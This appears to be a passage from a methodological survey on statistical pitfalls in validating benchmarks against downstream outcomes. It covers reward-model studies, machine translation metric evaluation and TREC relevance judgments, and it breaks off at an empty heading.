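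Some rows allow a direct check of this reading. Models 2, 13 and 14 share the same data, learning rate and number of epochs, but Model 2 starts from Tulu and the others from Llama Instruct. Model 2's policy scores 60.4, while the policies for Models 13 and 14 score 54.5 and 55.8. Model 15 trails its two Tulu counterparts, Models 4 and 7, by three to four points. Those gaps are several times the estimated noise between runs. The case against mismatched prompts is weaker, since Model 17 trails the same two counterparts by only 1.0 and 1.8 points. All of this evidence comes from one policy, one alternative starting model and one alternative data set.

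The advice about recipes fits these rows, because applying the top benchmark scorer's recipe to Tulu gave the second-best policy. But the gain came from matching, and among the strong matched models, a recipe with a higher benchmark score brought no visible benefit.

Other benchmarks follow the same pattern on these 17 models. The correlation between the original RewardBench and PPO falls from 0.81 to 0.14 when Model 12 is removed. The weak models also make benchmarks look more alike. The correlation between RewardBench 2 and the human-preference accuracy from Frick and colleagues' benchmark falls from 0.89 to 0.46 without the three weak models.

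### Why best-of-N gives a different answer

With best-of-N as the outcome, the correlation stays positive in every subset. The two outcomes differ most for the five mismatched reward models, where the correlation is 0.97 for best-of-N and −0.94 for PPO. Best-of-N closely resembles the benchmark's task, because in both a reward model picks from a fixed set of responses. In PPO, the policy keeps changing, and a reward model that chooses well among existing responses may still steer it badly.

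The larger experiment, with a correlation of 0.87 over 113 reward models, is much stronger evidence than any subset of the 17. Many of the 113 are probably related, but even if they carried only as much information as 20 unrelated models, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.70 to 0.95.

That result depends on which model generated the responses. Malik and colleagues first tried stronger generators, including the finished Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These models got so many of their 16 responses right that the choice of reward model made less difference, and even the outcome tasks stopped correlating with one another. This is another case of range restriction, this time in the outcome. The researchers therefore used the weaker Tulu 3 8B SFT, which was sensible for studying reward models, but the correlation could be lower for a developer with a stronger generator.

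The abstract of the conference version, *RewardEval*, still calls the benchmark "highly correlated with downstream performance". This is accurate for best-of-N with a weak generator, but not for PPO when the comparison is limited to reward models a developer would seriously consider.

### Outlier systems in machine translation

Translation researchers met the same problem several years earlier. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares automatic metrics each year by how well they correlate with human ratings of the competing systems, usually 10 to 15 per language pair. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, recalculated the 2019 results without systems whose quality was far from the rest. The metric YiSi-2 in the table compares a translation with the source text instead of with a human translation.

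| Language pair | Systems | Removed | Metric | r with all systems | r without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22 | 2 | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | 22 | 2 | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | 11 | 2 | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| English–Russian | 12 | 1 | YiSi-2 | −0.77 | 0.13 |
| Gujarati–English | 11 | 1 | YiSi-2 | −0.57 | 0.82 |

For English–German, YiSi-2 correctly gave a very bad system a low score. That one system produced a correlation of 0.92, even though YiSi-2's scores for the other systems were unrelated to their quality. In the last two rows, outliers had the opposite effect. YiSi-2 gave one poor English–Russian system a very high score, which made the correlation strongly negative.

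Mathur and colleagues use medians to find outliers, because an extreme system distorts the mean and standard deviation. They take the distance of each human score from the median score, multiply the median of those distances by 1.483, and remove any system whose human score is more than 2.5 times that amount from the median score. The rule uses only human scores, so it cannot remove a system just because the metric's score for it was wrong.

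Applying this rule to the 17 PPO scores removes Models 11, 12 and 13 and leaves a correlation of −0.15. Model 13 has the highest benchmark score, and its poor policy is one of the study's most important findings. Mathur and colleagues note that removing a system that a metric badly overrates makes the metric look better, so reporting only the correlation without outliers is not ideal either. Studies can publish the correlations with and without outliers instead of choosing one.

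Mathur and colleagues also re-examined a result from the 2019 competition. For seven of 18 language pairs, correlations fell towards zero or below when the organisers kept only the best few systems, which suggested that metrics fail on good translations. Mathur and colleagues calculated correlations for a fixed number of consecutively ranked systems at a time, moving along the ranking. For German–English, BLEU had a correlation of −1 with human scores over the top four systems and 1 over those ranked second to fifth, although the two groups differed by only one system. They found no consistent link between the correlations and the systems' quality, and concluded that samples this small, with systems this similar, cannot show whether metrics fail on good translations.

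Mixing different kinds of systems may have weakened correlations in machine translation too. BLEU's correlation with human ratings was low in most years from 2006 to 2012. Mathur and colleagues mention as a possible reason that the competition then included good rule-based systems, which tend to get low BLEU scores. The systems changed in later years, while BLEU stayed nearly the same.

Even without outliers, the mix of systems can also determine which metric ranks highest. Human annotators count errors of adequacy (wrong meaning) and fluency (unnatural language). *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) found that systems in five recent WMT data sets varied more in adequacy (average variance 0.36) than in fluency (0.12). The official ranking therefore agreed with the adequacy ranking on 96 percent of system pairs and with the fluency ranking on 76 percent,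 which favours metrics that detect errors of meaning. The paper attributes part of this imbalance to the choice of systems and part to the penalties that annotators attach to each error.

Their remedy was to add artificial systems. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, object that these are unlike real ones, and instead give the real systems unequal weights to reach a chosen balance. Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, which Shayegh and Kazemi report as 1/Σw², where the weights w add up to 1. Ten equally weighted systems have an effective sample size of 10. If one system gets half the weight and the other nine share the rest equally, it falls to 3.6.

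### Why related models count for less

Models in the same family, meaning those that share a base model, training data or a developer, tend to have similar scores. Like related tasks, they therefore add less information than unrelated ones. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that lies between families, which is also the correlation between the scores of two models in the same family.

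Suppose a study has several families of m models each, and every score has variance σ². The sum of one family's scores then has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms, each equal to ICC·σ²:

mσ² + m(m − 1)·ICC·σ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ICC].

For m unrelated models, the variance would be mσ². The factor in square brackets is called the design effect, and dividing the number of models by it gives the effective sample size. With 24 models in six families of four and an ICC of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8. The effective sample size is 24/2.8 = 8.6, so the 24 models carry about as much information as nine unrelated ones.

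Adding more models to each family would hardly help, because six families with an ICC of 0.6 can be equivalent to at most 6/0.6 = 10 independent models. Twelve families of two, also 24 models, would be equivalent to 15.

This formula is exact for an average score. For a correlation, the loss is often smaller, because related models repeat the same evidence only to the extent that they are alike on both the benchmark and the outcome. If the relationship is the same within families as between them, the formula uses the product of the benchmark and outcome ICCs instead of a single ICC. With 0.6 for both, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.08, and the 24 models provide as much information as between 11 and 12 independent models. If the relationship differs between families, as it did between matched and mismatched reward models, the figure of nine is safer but may still be too high.

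| Assumption about 24 models | Effective sample size | 95% interval around r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All unrelated | 24 | 0.26 to 0.81 |
| Six families, ICC 0.6 for both scores, same relationship throughout | 11.5 | 0.02 to 0.88 |
| Six families, simple formula with ICC 0.6 | 8.6 | −0.14 to 0.91 |

Frick and colleagues' nine reward models include three same-developer pairs, which allow a rough estimate of the ICC but are far too few for a reliable one. Half the average squared difference within pairs, divided by the total variance, gives the share of variance within families. Subtracting that share from one gives an ICC of about 0.28 for benchmark accuracy and 0.44 for the Arena Score. With these values, the nine models carry about as much information as eight independent ones, so shared developers would widen the interval only slightly.

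The same calculation applies to related test questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 prompts written from each template, an ICC of only 0.1 cuts the effective number of prompts to 29 percent of the total. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance advice, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a measured ICC of about 0.90, so its thousands of questions provide about as much information as 130 independent ones.

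### How similar are models from one family?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 349 models on a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guessing. This agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Counting developers may therefore overstate how many independent models a study has, especially if it covers only the strongest ones. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, also warn that different providers or architectures do not ensure independent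 behaviour.

A model's lineage also helps predict its scores. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) estimated the benchmark results of models derived from a common base. Predictions from a method that used lineage had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual results, compared with 0.46 for the next best method.

A meta-evaluation could not use any of these figures directly as the ICC in the formula, because two related models can fail on the same questions and still have quite different average scores, for example if one is much larger. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 leaderboard entries, many of them altered copies of a few base models, which they call "pseudo-replication". In their analysis, model size was linked to about 40 percent of the variance in scores, while the model's contributor explained about 9 percent and its architecture explained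 less. An ICC of 0.6 may therefore be plausible for variants of one model at one size but too high for a family with both very small and very large models.

How researchers measure similarity also matters. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, studied five fine-tuned versions of one small Qwen model on two tests. The typical correlation between two versions was about 0.90 across all questions pooled. For the average of the two test scores, which is what a leaderboard would rank, it was 0.46, because the smaller test contributed most of the noise. That figure rose to 0.92 when they redrew whole subjects of the larger test instead of single questions. These correlations describe how scores vary together when the questions change, so they are not ICCs either, but they show why a study should estimate similarity from the same scores that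 it correlates.

Reward models are particularly prone to this problem because so many share a base model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the top 30 entries on the original RewardBench in December 2024 were built on Llama 3 models. A study that sampled from the top of that leaderboard would get closely related models with a narrow range of quality. All 17 reward models in the PPO experiment descend from Llama 3.1 8B. They can show how scores and outcomes vary among models descended from that base, but they count as only a single case when generalizing to other base models.

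### When weak models belong in the sample

Developers use benchmarks both to choose among good reward models and to reject bad ones, for example after a labelling error or a failed training run. Only a sample that includes bad models can test how well a benchmark serves the second purpose. RewardBench 2 serves it well on the available evidence, with 42 of 45 pairs in the right order. Malik and colleagues describe the models with flipped labels as a control, and they are useful for that purpose.

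Their results also suggest that a rejection threshold might lie between benchmark scores of 41.4 and 49.8. Among matched reward models, PPO results were good at the higher score and clearly worse at the lower one. The lower score comes from only one model, which was trained on flipped labels, so a reward model that scores 41 for some other reason might behave differently.

A benchmark can correlate strongly with an outcome across a wide range of models and still be of little help in choosing among the best ones. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 base models and found that the base models' scores on several ordinary benchmarks correlated at 0.8 or more with the quality of the reward models. Yet the top base models on those benchmarks overlapped relatively little with the ones that produced the best reward models.

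The remedy is to report the correlation for the whole sample, for the range in which developers will choose, and for each group that might behave differently. Such a check in *BenchScope* (2026) supported the overall result. BBH and MMLU-Pro, two tests on a public leaderboard, ranked models very similarly in all seven subsets by family, openness and size (rho between 0.88 and 0.97). Researchers should define the groups before they see the correlations, because a set of 17 models almost always contains some subset with a striking correlation.

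A correlation within a small group of models also needs a confidence interval. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about cell biology, reports a correlation of 0.94 between its multiple-choice and open-ended scores over 11 models. The correlation is 0.96 for the seven open-weight models and 0.21 for the four proprietary ones. With only four models, the interval around 0.21 runs from −0.94 to 0.97, so the proprietary models might follow the same pattern as the open-weight ones or no pattern at all.

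When models are related, intervals should treat the family as the unit. Researchers can average the scores within each family, or resample whole families in a bootstrap if there are enough of them. Tieman and Markou apply the same principle to pairs of models. Their 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so they resample models instead of pairs. With only a few families, leaving out one at a time is more informative than a bootstrap, and it would show whether a result depends on a single family.

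## How can one benchmark be shown to predict better than another?

To show that one benchmark predicts outcomes better than another, a study has to test the difference between their correlations with those outcomes. This often takes more models than showing that either correlation is above zero. *R-Align*, for example, reports a correlation of 0.947 for its own score and 0.366 for ordinary accuracy. It appears to have used seven reward models, and with so few, the standard test gives a p-value of 0.07 for the difference.

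### Why two p-values are not a comparison

Papers often report that a new benchmark's correlation is significant and the rival's is not. García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, shows why this is little evidence that the new benchmark predicts better. With 120 data points, a correlation of 0.180 is significant at the 5 percent level and one of 0.179 is not, although the two are practically the same. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, cite reviews that found this mistake in neuroscience.

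Checking whether the two correlations' separate confidence intervals overlap can miss a significant difference between them. Both correlations use the same outcomes, so some of the random variation in those outcomes cancels when one correlation is subtracted from the other. The separate intervals don't account for this cancellation.

The amount that cancels depends on how strongly the two benchmarks correlate with each other. A formula-based test of the difference therefore needs each benchmark's correlation with the outcome and the correlation between the two benchmarks. García-Pérez notes that papers rarely report the last of these.

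### The Williams and Steiger tests

Let r₁ and r₂ be the two benchmarks' correlations with the outcome, r₁₂ their correlation with each other, r̄ the average of r₁ and r₂, and n the number of models. The test that E. J. Williams published in 1959 computes

t = (r₁ − r₂) · √{(n − 3)(1 + r₁₂) / [2R + r̄²(1 − r₁₂)³(n − 3)/(n − 1)]},

where R = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂. If the true correlations are equal, t approximately follows Student's t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom.

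Steiger's test starts from Fisher's transformation. It converts r₁ and r₂ to z₁ and z₂ and computes

z = (z₁ − z₂) · √(n − 3)/√(2 − 2c),

where c estimates the correlation between the chance errors in z₁ and z₂:

c = [r₁₂(1 − 2r̄²) − ½r̄²(1 − 2r̄² − r₁₂²)]/(1 − r̄²)².

A z beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5 percent level.

García-Pérez simulated ten tests of this kind with 20 to 200 data points. Five can't be recommended because their false-positive rates were too far from 5 percent. The other five, which included Williams's and Steiger's tests, had nearly the same power, and Williams's was the most accurate. None was reliable for every non-normal distribution he tried, and strongly skewed scores made them least reliable. Most studies of reward models use samples smaller than any he simulated.

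Diedenhofen and Musch's free software runs all ten tests at once, which makes it easy to pick the most favourable result afterwards. García-Pérez found 27 psychology papers from 2023 that had used the software for these tests, and ten of those papers did not report which test they had chosen.

Even a large gap between two correlations can fall short of significance with a moderate sample. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) applied Williams's test to ratings of 40 dialogues. One language model's ratings correlated with a human annotator's at 0.309, compared with 0.015 for BLEU, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). Another model's ratings correlated at 0.552, which was significantly higher than BLEU (p = 0.006).

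Both tests were designed for Pearson's r. For Spearman's rho, *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) uses a similar test by Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin.

### Resampling the difference

Resampling avoids the assumption that scores are normally distributed. The paired bootstrap resamples models, keeping each model's two benchmark scores and outcome together, and computes the difference between the two correlations in each resample. It otherwise works like the percentile bootstrap for a single correlation, and has the same faults with fewer than about ten models.

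The paired permutation test asks how often a difference this large would appear if the two benchmarks were interchangeable:

1. Rescale both sets of benchmark scores to the same mean and standard deviation.
2. For each model, swap its two benchmark scores with probability one half.
3. Recompute both correlations and their difference.
4. Repeat, and take the share of differences at least as large as the observed one in either direction.

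With n models there are 2ⁿ possible arrangements, so a small study can list them all. With five models there are 32, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.063. A comparison based on five models therefore cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level with this test.

A study with separate scores for each test input can also swap all the scores for an input, or swap single scores independently. Deutsch and colleagues recommend swapping single scores. Their simulation compared ROUGE-1, a word-overlap metric, with a version that scored only a random part of each summary and was therefore almost certainly worse. With 16 systems, Williams's test and the paired bootstrap almost never detected the difference in system-level correlations, and swapping single scores detected it more often.

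They attribute the failure of Williams's test to the fairly low correlation, about 0.6, between ROUGE-1 and the human ratings. In German–English translation data from 2019, where correlations averaged 0.9, Williams's test found significant differences in 81 of 231 pairs of metrics. When they shifted the correlations to average 0.6, the test found only three.

Swapping single scores gives the test more power than swapping whole models, but it probably provides little evidence about whether the result would hold for other systems. With 100 inputs per system, about half of each system's scores change places, so both metrics end up with nearly the same average for that system. The shuffled differences then mostly reflect noise between inputs. Swapping whole models better suits a claim about new reward models, even though it has less power.

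### R-Align: 0.947 against 0.366

*R-Align*, from February 2026, studies generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing between two responses. Such a model can choose the right response for a bad reason, for example because that response contains a bulleted list. The paper therefore proposes a fidelity score, which gives a model credit for a pair only if it chooses the right response and Gemini 3 Pro judges that its reasoning matches a reference explanation.

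The idea came from a failed training run. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, but the policy trained with RRM-32B got worse while the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, the reasoning behind 59 percent of RRM-32B's correct choices did not match the reference, compared with 40 percent for Qwen3-14B.

The paper then correlates both scores with the average performance of the trained policies on eight tests. It does not state how many reward models this involves, but it prints policy results for six:

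| Reward model | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 (%) | Fidelity score (%) | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| GenRM-RLVR-8B | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| GenRM-R-Align-8B | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| GenRM-RLVR-14B | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| GenRM-R-Align-14B | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 30.6 | about 54.8 (inferred) |

Adding RRM-32B with a policy average of about 54.8 reproduces five of the six published correlations, including both for HelpSteer3, so the sample very probably consisted of these seven models. The next table shows the results without RRM-32B.

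| Benchmark | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, published | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.81 | 0.947 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.66 | 0.924 | 0.81 |
| Human preferences from Frick and colleagues | 0.220 | 0.65 | 0.963 | 0.92 |

The fidelity score stays ahead on all three benchmarks, but its lead on HelpSteer3 shrinks from 0.58 to 0.08. All three benchmarks use the same reward models and policies, so they don't independently confirm the result.

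For the seven models on HelpSteer3, the correlation between accuracy and fidelity is 0.26. Williams's test gives t = 2.47 with four degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.07, while Steiger's test gives a p-value of 0.04. Both tests are reputable, but the result is significant at the 0.05 level only under Steiger's. Excluding RRM-32B raises the p-value from Williams's test to 0.61.

The permutation test is much less favourable. Of the 128 ways to swap the scores, 42 give a difference at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.33. Swapping only RRM-32B's two scores turns the fidelity score's lead of 0.58 into a deficit of 0.32. A paired bootstrap would also depend heavily on this model.

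RRM-32B is worth keeping in the analysis because the fidelity score indicated that this reward model would damage a policy, while accuracy did not. A developer would care more about avoiding that failure than about ranking six reward models whose policies all improved. But the researchers invented the score because of this failure, so RRM-32B can't also serve as an independent test of the score.

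The fidelity score's correlation with policy quality stays between 0.90 and 0.99 whichever model is left out, so it is fairly stable in this sample. The correlation for accuracy ranges from −0.12 to 0.81. The data therefore support the claim that fidelity predicts policy quality more strongly than the claim that accuracy doesn't. Even the evidence for fidelity is limited, because six of the seven reward models start from Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B.

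The paper already reports scores for two reward models that would make a useful new test. RM-R1-DS-32B and RM-R1-Qwen-32B have similar accuracies on HelpSteer3, 73.2 and 75.1 percent, but their fidelity scores are 36.1 and 50.4. A line fitted to the seven models' fidelity scores predicts that policies trained with these two reward models would differ by about four points, while a line fitted to accuracy predicts about one point. Training the two policies would test the fidelity score on cases that played no part in its design, though two more runs would not settle which measure predicts better.

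### CARB: 17 reward models and a missing correlation

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, from September 2025, has a larger sample. Its benchmark, CARB, covers ten cultures and tests whether a reward model can pick the one suitable response out of four. The researchers used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to train Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT with each of 17 reward models. GRPO is a variant of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. They then tested the trained policies on three multilingual tests of cultural knowledge.

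The reported r² is above 0.6 for CARB and below 0.1 for M-RewardBench, a translated version of RewardBench. Each benchmark was tested for significance separately, so these results do not show that CARB predicts better.

A direct test requires the correlation between CARB and M-RewardBench. Suppose the r² values are exactly 0.6 and 0.1, with both correlations positive. Williams's test then gives a p-value of about 0.09 if the two benchmarks are uncorrelated and about 0.02 if their correlation is 0.5. The difference becomes significant at a correlation of about 0.3. Two accuracy benchmarks applied to the same reward models could easily correlate that strongly, and the true r² values are further apart than 0.6 and 0.1. CARB's lead is therefore probably real for these outcomes, and publishing both sets of scores would let anyone check.

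The scores would also show whether a few weak reward models account for most of the correlation, as they did in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment, which also used 17 reward models and the same starting policy. If several of the 17 reward models share a base model, the test should treat them as related.

Another reason for caution about CARB's lead is that GPT-4o wrote some of its questions, translated others, and also graded the policies on two of the three outcome tests. If GPT-4o favors certain kinds of answers as culturally suitable, CARB may share that preference with those outcomes while M-RewardBench does not. Human ratings of the policies would help rule this out. The best-of-N experiments, with 20 reward models, agree with the GRPO results, but they use the same outcome tests.

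### How many models does a comparison need?

The sample size for a comparison follows from the same reasoning as for a single correlation. With ζ₁ and ζ₂ as the true correlations after Fisher's transformation, 80 percent power requires about

n = 3 + 2(1 − c) · [2.80/(ζ₁ − ζ₂)]².

The table uses a version of c by Dunn and Clark, which keeps the two true correlations separate instead of averaging them.

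| True correlations with the outcome | Models needed if the benchmarks correlate at 0.5 | At 0.8 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 40 | 18 | 9 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 72 | 63 | 36 |
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 231 | 119 | 63 |

Detecting a given difference takes fewer models when the benchmarks are similar, because chance variation in the outcomes affects both more equally. García-Pérez found the same pattern in his simulations. In practice, though, similar benchmarks tend to predict about equally well, so the difference is smaller and harder to detect. The entry of nine is only a rough guide because the approximation is untested in samples that small.

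Ten models are enough to show that a benchmark's correlation of 0.8 with the outcome is above zero, but showing that it is higher than another benchmark's 0.7 can take more than 200. A study with 17 reward models can therefore distinguish a good benchmark from one that hardly predicts the outcome, but it has little chance of distinguishing between two good ones.

### The best of 74 correlations

The tests so far assume that the researchers chose both benchmarks before seeing the outcomes. If they tried many scores and reported the best, luck will have inflated its correlation with the outcome. Suppose five scores each have a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and their errors are independent. In studies of nine models, the highest of the five observed correlations would typically be about 0.77.

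That is also the main result in Frick and colleagues' study of nine reward models. The paper displays 25 correlations for tasks with checkable answers, from five metrics on five benchmarks. It displays another 49 for human preferences, from seven metrics on seven categories of prompt. If all 74 true correlations were zero and the cells were independent, the chance that at least one would reach 0.77 would be about 43 percent:

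1 − (1 − 0.0076)⁷⁴ = 0.43,

where 0.0076 is the chance for a single correlation over nine models. The highest of the 74 would exceed 0.75 about half the time. With 113 models, the corresponding figure would be only 0.22.

The cells are far from independent, because many use the same response pairs and all use the same nine outcomes. If they carried as much information as 20 independent correlations, the chance would fall to 14 percent. Accuracy, which performed best on human preferences, is also the metric most people would have chosen in advance. The search therefore probably accounts for some of the result's strength, but not all of it.

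The correlation of 0.80 for accuracy in the weakest categories came from a further search over ways of combining the category scores. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit any domain in which its reward model is weak. This hypothesis is reasonable, but because it came from the results for these nine models, confirming it requires testing other models.

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 74 tests, each correlation needs a p-value below 0.0007, which with nine models requires a correlation of about 0.91. The correction treats the tests as if they overlapped as little as possible, so it is too strict for closely related cells. Deutsch and colleagues use it when they compare each summarisation metric with all the others.

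A permutation test of the maximum takes the overlap into account:

1. Shuffle the outcomes among the models.
2. Recompute every correlation in the search and record the highest.
3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. Compare the highest observed correlation with the recorded maxima.

Related cells rise and fall together in each shuffle, so the test does not treat them as independent. It must include every score the researchers tried, including those they did not publish.

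Neither correction removes the inflation from the estimate itself. A study can do that by choosing the best score on one set of models and measuring its correlation on another. Splitting nine models would leave four or five in each set, which is too few. Training policies with Frick and colleagues' five unused reward models would have provided new data. When new training runs aren't feasible, researchers can name one main score before collecting the outcomes and present the rest as exploratory.

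### What machine translation researchers do

Machine translation researchers have compared many metrics every year since 2007, so they have tried several solutions. For some years, the WMT competition used Williams's test and named a metric a winner if no other metric significantly beat it. This avoided overclaiming, but many metrics often tied for first place. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* reports that nine metrics shared first place for Chinese–English in 2017.

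WMT later adopted pairwise accuracy. This measure suits the main use of a metric, which is choosing between two systems, but it is coarse. Fourteen systems form 91 pairs, so only 92 values are possible, and most metrics fall within a narrow part of that range. In the 2022 English–German data, 21 metrics had only 11 different values, and five of the metrics tied.

Soft pairwise accuracy, the version by Thompson and colleagues that compares p-values instead of winners, gave all 21 metrics different values. It also raised the number of metric pairs that differed significantly from 108 to 163 out of 210. WMT adopted it in 2024.

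Thompson and colleagues also tested how much each measure depends on the choice of systems by removing translation systems at random and comparing the new ranking of metrics with the one from all systems. Across 1,000 trials per setting, soft pairwise accuracy changed the ranking less than ordinary pairwise accuracy did in all six data sets. This is useful evidence for small studies, where adding or removing one model can change a ranking. However, they compared each measure only with its own full ranking, so the results show that soft pairwise accuracy is more consistent but don't show whether it finds the best metric more often. Their significance tests swap scores by input and keep the systems fixed, so the additional significant differences apply only to the systems in the competition.

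Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, published in August, propose a different goal. In prediction-powered evaluation, people rate a small sample of outputs and an automatic metric scores a much larger one. To compare two systems, the method takes the metric's average difference on the unrated inputs and corrects it with the rated ones:

estimate = λ · (average metric difference on unrated inputs) + average of (human difference − λ · metric difference) on rated inputs.

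For any fixed λ, the metric's bias cancels on average. The best λ depends on how closely the metric follows the human ratings, and is zero for a useless metric. With many unrated inputs, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and metric differences, so a correlation of 0.6 saves about 36 percent. The paper's new measure, the prediction-powered saving ratio, is this share averaged over all pairs of systems.

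The paper compares five measures on six WMT data sets with 11 to 17 systems each. The table pools the paper's counts of significant differences over all 2,821 pairs of metrics.

| Measure | Pairs of metrics that differ significantly |
|---|---|
| Prediction-powered saving ratio | 87% |
| Pearson's r | 79% |
| Soft pairwise accuracy | 70% |
| Spearman's rho | 64% |
| Kendall's tau | 59% |

Pearson's r detected more differences than soft pairwise accuracy did in every data set, so the advantage of soft pairwise accuracy is mainly over measures that use only rank order. Gao, Sicilia and Shi also criticise soft pairwise accuracy for treating p-values as measures of confidence, which they are not.

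The saving ratio also gave the most stable rankings. The researchers ranked the metrics on random samples of 100 to 1,000 inputs and compared each ranking with the one from all inputs. They kept the systems fixed, so they measured stability across inputs, whereas Thompson and colleagues measured stability across systems. This test favors the saving ratio because each of its correlations is computed over hundreds of inputs, while Pearson's r uses one average per system.

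The researchers warn that the saving ratio, though more stable, is not a replacement for the other measures. It squares each correlation, so a metric that consistently rates worse translations higher can score as well as one that rates better translations higher. Such a metric is still useful for reducing noise once human ratings correct it, but a developer who relied on it alone would choose the wrong system.

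For studies of reward models, the method could reduce the number of human votes each policy needs, but it would not reduce the number of policies a study has to train. Earlier versions already handle votes that compare two answers.

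## When does information retrieval treat two rankings as the same?

Researchers in information retrieval often treat two rankings of search systems as equivalent if Kendall's tau between them is at least 0.9. The threshold came from experiments that replaced one person's relevance judgments with another's, and it roughly describes how little the rankings changed. It transfers poorly to other sets of systems, especially to a set of ten.

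### How TREC ranks search systems

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has organised TREC since 1992. Research groups receive the same documents and the same topics, usually 50, and each group submits one or more runs. A run is one system's ranked list of up to 1,000 documents for every topic. In the traditional procedure, NIST pools the top 100 documents from the runs, and an assessor, usually the person who wrote the topic, judges every document in the pool. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant. Each run gets an average precision score on each topic, and the runs are ranked by their mean score over topics.

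Judging documents for relevance takes a lot of work. In TREC's first eight years, the pools averaged 1,464 documents per topic, or about 73,000 judgments a year. At two judgments a minute, that is about 75 working days for one person. Researchers have therefore proposed shallower pools, fewer topics and cheaper judges, and each proposal needs evidence that it would lead to the same conclusions about which systems are better.

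Critics of the full procedure argued that people disagree too much about relevance for their judgments to support an evaluation. Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, replies that the purpose of evaluation is to compare systems, so disagreements "matter only if relative measures based on those judgments change". A system's absolute score changes when the assessor changes, and scores from different collections are not comparable. The natural test of whether disagreements matter is to score the same runs with two sets of judgments and compare the rankings.

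### Replacing the assessor

Ellen Voorhees of NIST published this test in 1998, and again in 2000 in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*. She had three independent sets of judgments for 48 topics from TREC-4, the fourth annual round, one from the original assessor and two from others. According to *Experiment 1*, a NIST slide about the study, 14 people took part. Of the documents that at least one of two assessors considered relevant, only 42 to 49 percent were considered relevant by both.

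Choosing one of the three assessors for each topic gives 3⁴⁸ possible sets of judgments, so Voorhees used a random sample of them. She ranked 33 runs with each sampled set and compared the rankings. NIST's *Consistency* reports a mean tau of 0.938. Since 33 runs form 528 pairs, two rankings typically had about 16 pairs in opposite order.

The result held for other measures, queries and types of assessor, and for judgments made by groups. It also held for question answering at TREC-8. NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* gives a mean tau of 0.963 between rankings based on different single judges, and 0.956 between those rankings and one based on adjudicated judgments. These values correspond to 15 and 18 reversed pairs of systems, which implies that 41 systems were ranked.

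NIST's *Why Is Relative Effectiveness Stable?* gives two reasons why system rankings change little when assessors disagree about relevance. Averaging over many topics evens out the disagreements, and rankings were already highly correlated with 25 topics. Most topics also have a core of documents that all assessors consider relevant, and search systems tend to rank these above the doubtful ones.

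If either condition fails, the rankings can become unstable. In *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents*, Voorhees (2001) asked assessors to pick the single best page for a topic. They often chose different pages, and evaluation results based on the best page varied widely between assessors, because with only one page per topic there was no set of agreed pages to stabilise the scores.

The assessors also need to be comparable. *Relevance Assessment: Are Judges Exchangeable and Does It Matter?* (Bailey et al., 2008) compared three groups of assessors. Two groups of subject experts, one of which knew the document collection better, produced similar rankings of systems. A third group without subject expertise produced a different ranking.

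### From a result to a threshold

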